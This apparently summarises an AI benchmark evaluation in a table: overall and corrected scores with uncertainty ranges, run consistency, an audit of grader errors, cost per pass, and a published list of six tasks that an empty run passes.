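| Main score | 54.0% of all runs; 95% margin of ±7.6 points for similar tasks |
| Effect of missing results | 54% if all 50 had failed, 64% if all had passed |
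| Consistency | all five runs passed on 31 tasks, some on 47, none on 22 |
| Review of the grader | 120 random graded runs; 2 of 40 unsuccessful runs passed, 8 of 80 successful runs failed |
| Corrected score | 64.7% of graded runs; plausible range 56–73% |
| Cost | $200 including failed runs, or $0.74 per pass |
| Known faults | six tasks that an empty run passes; list published with the results |
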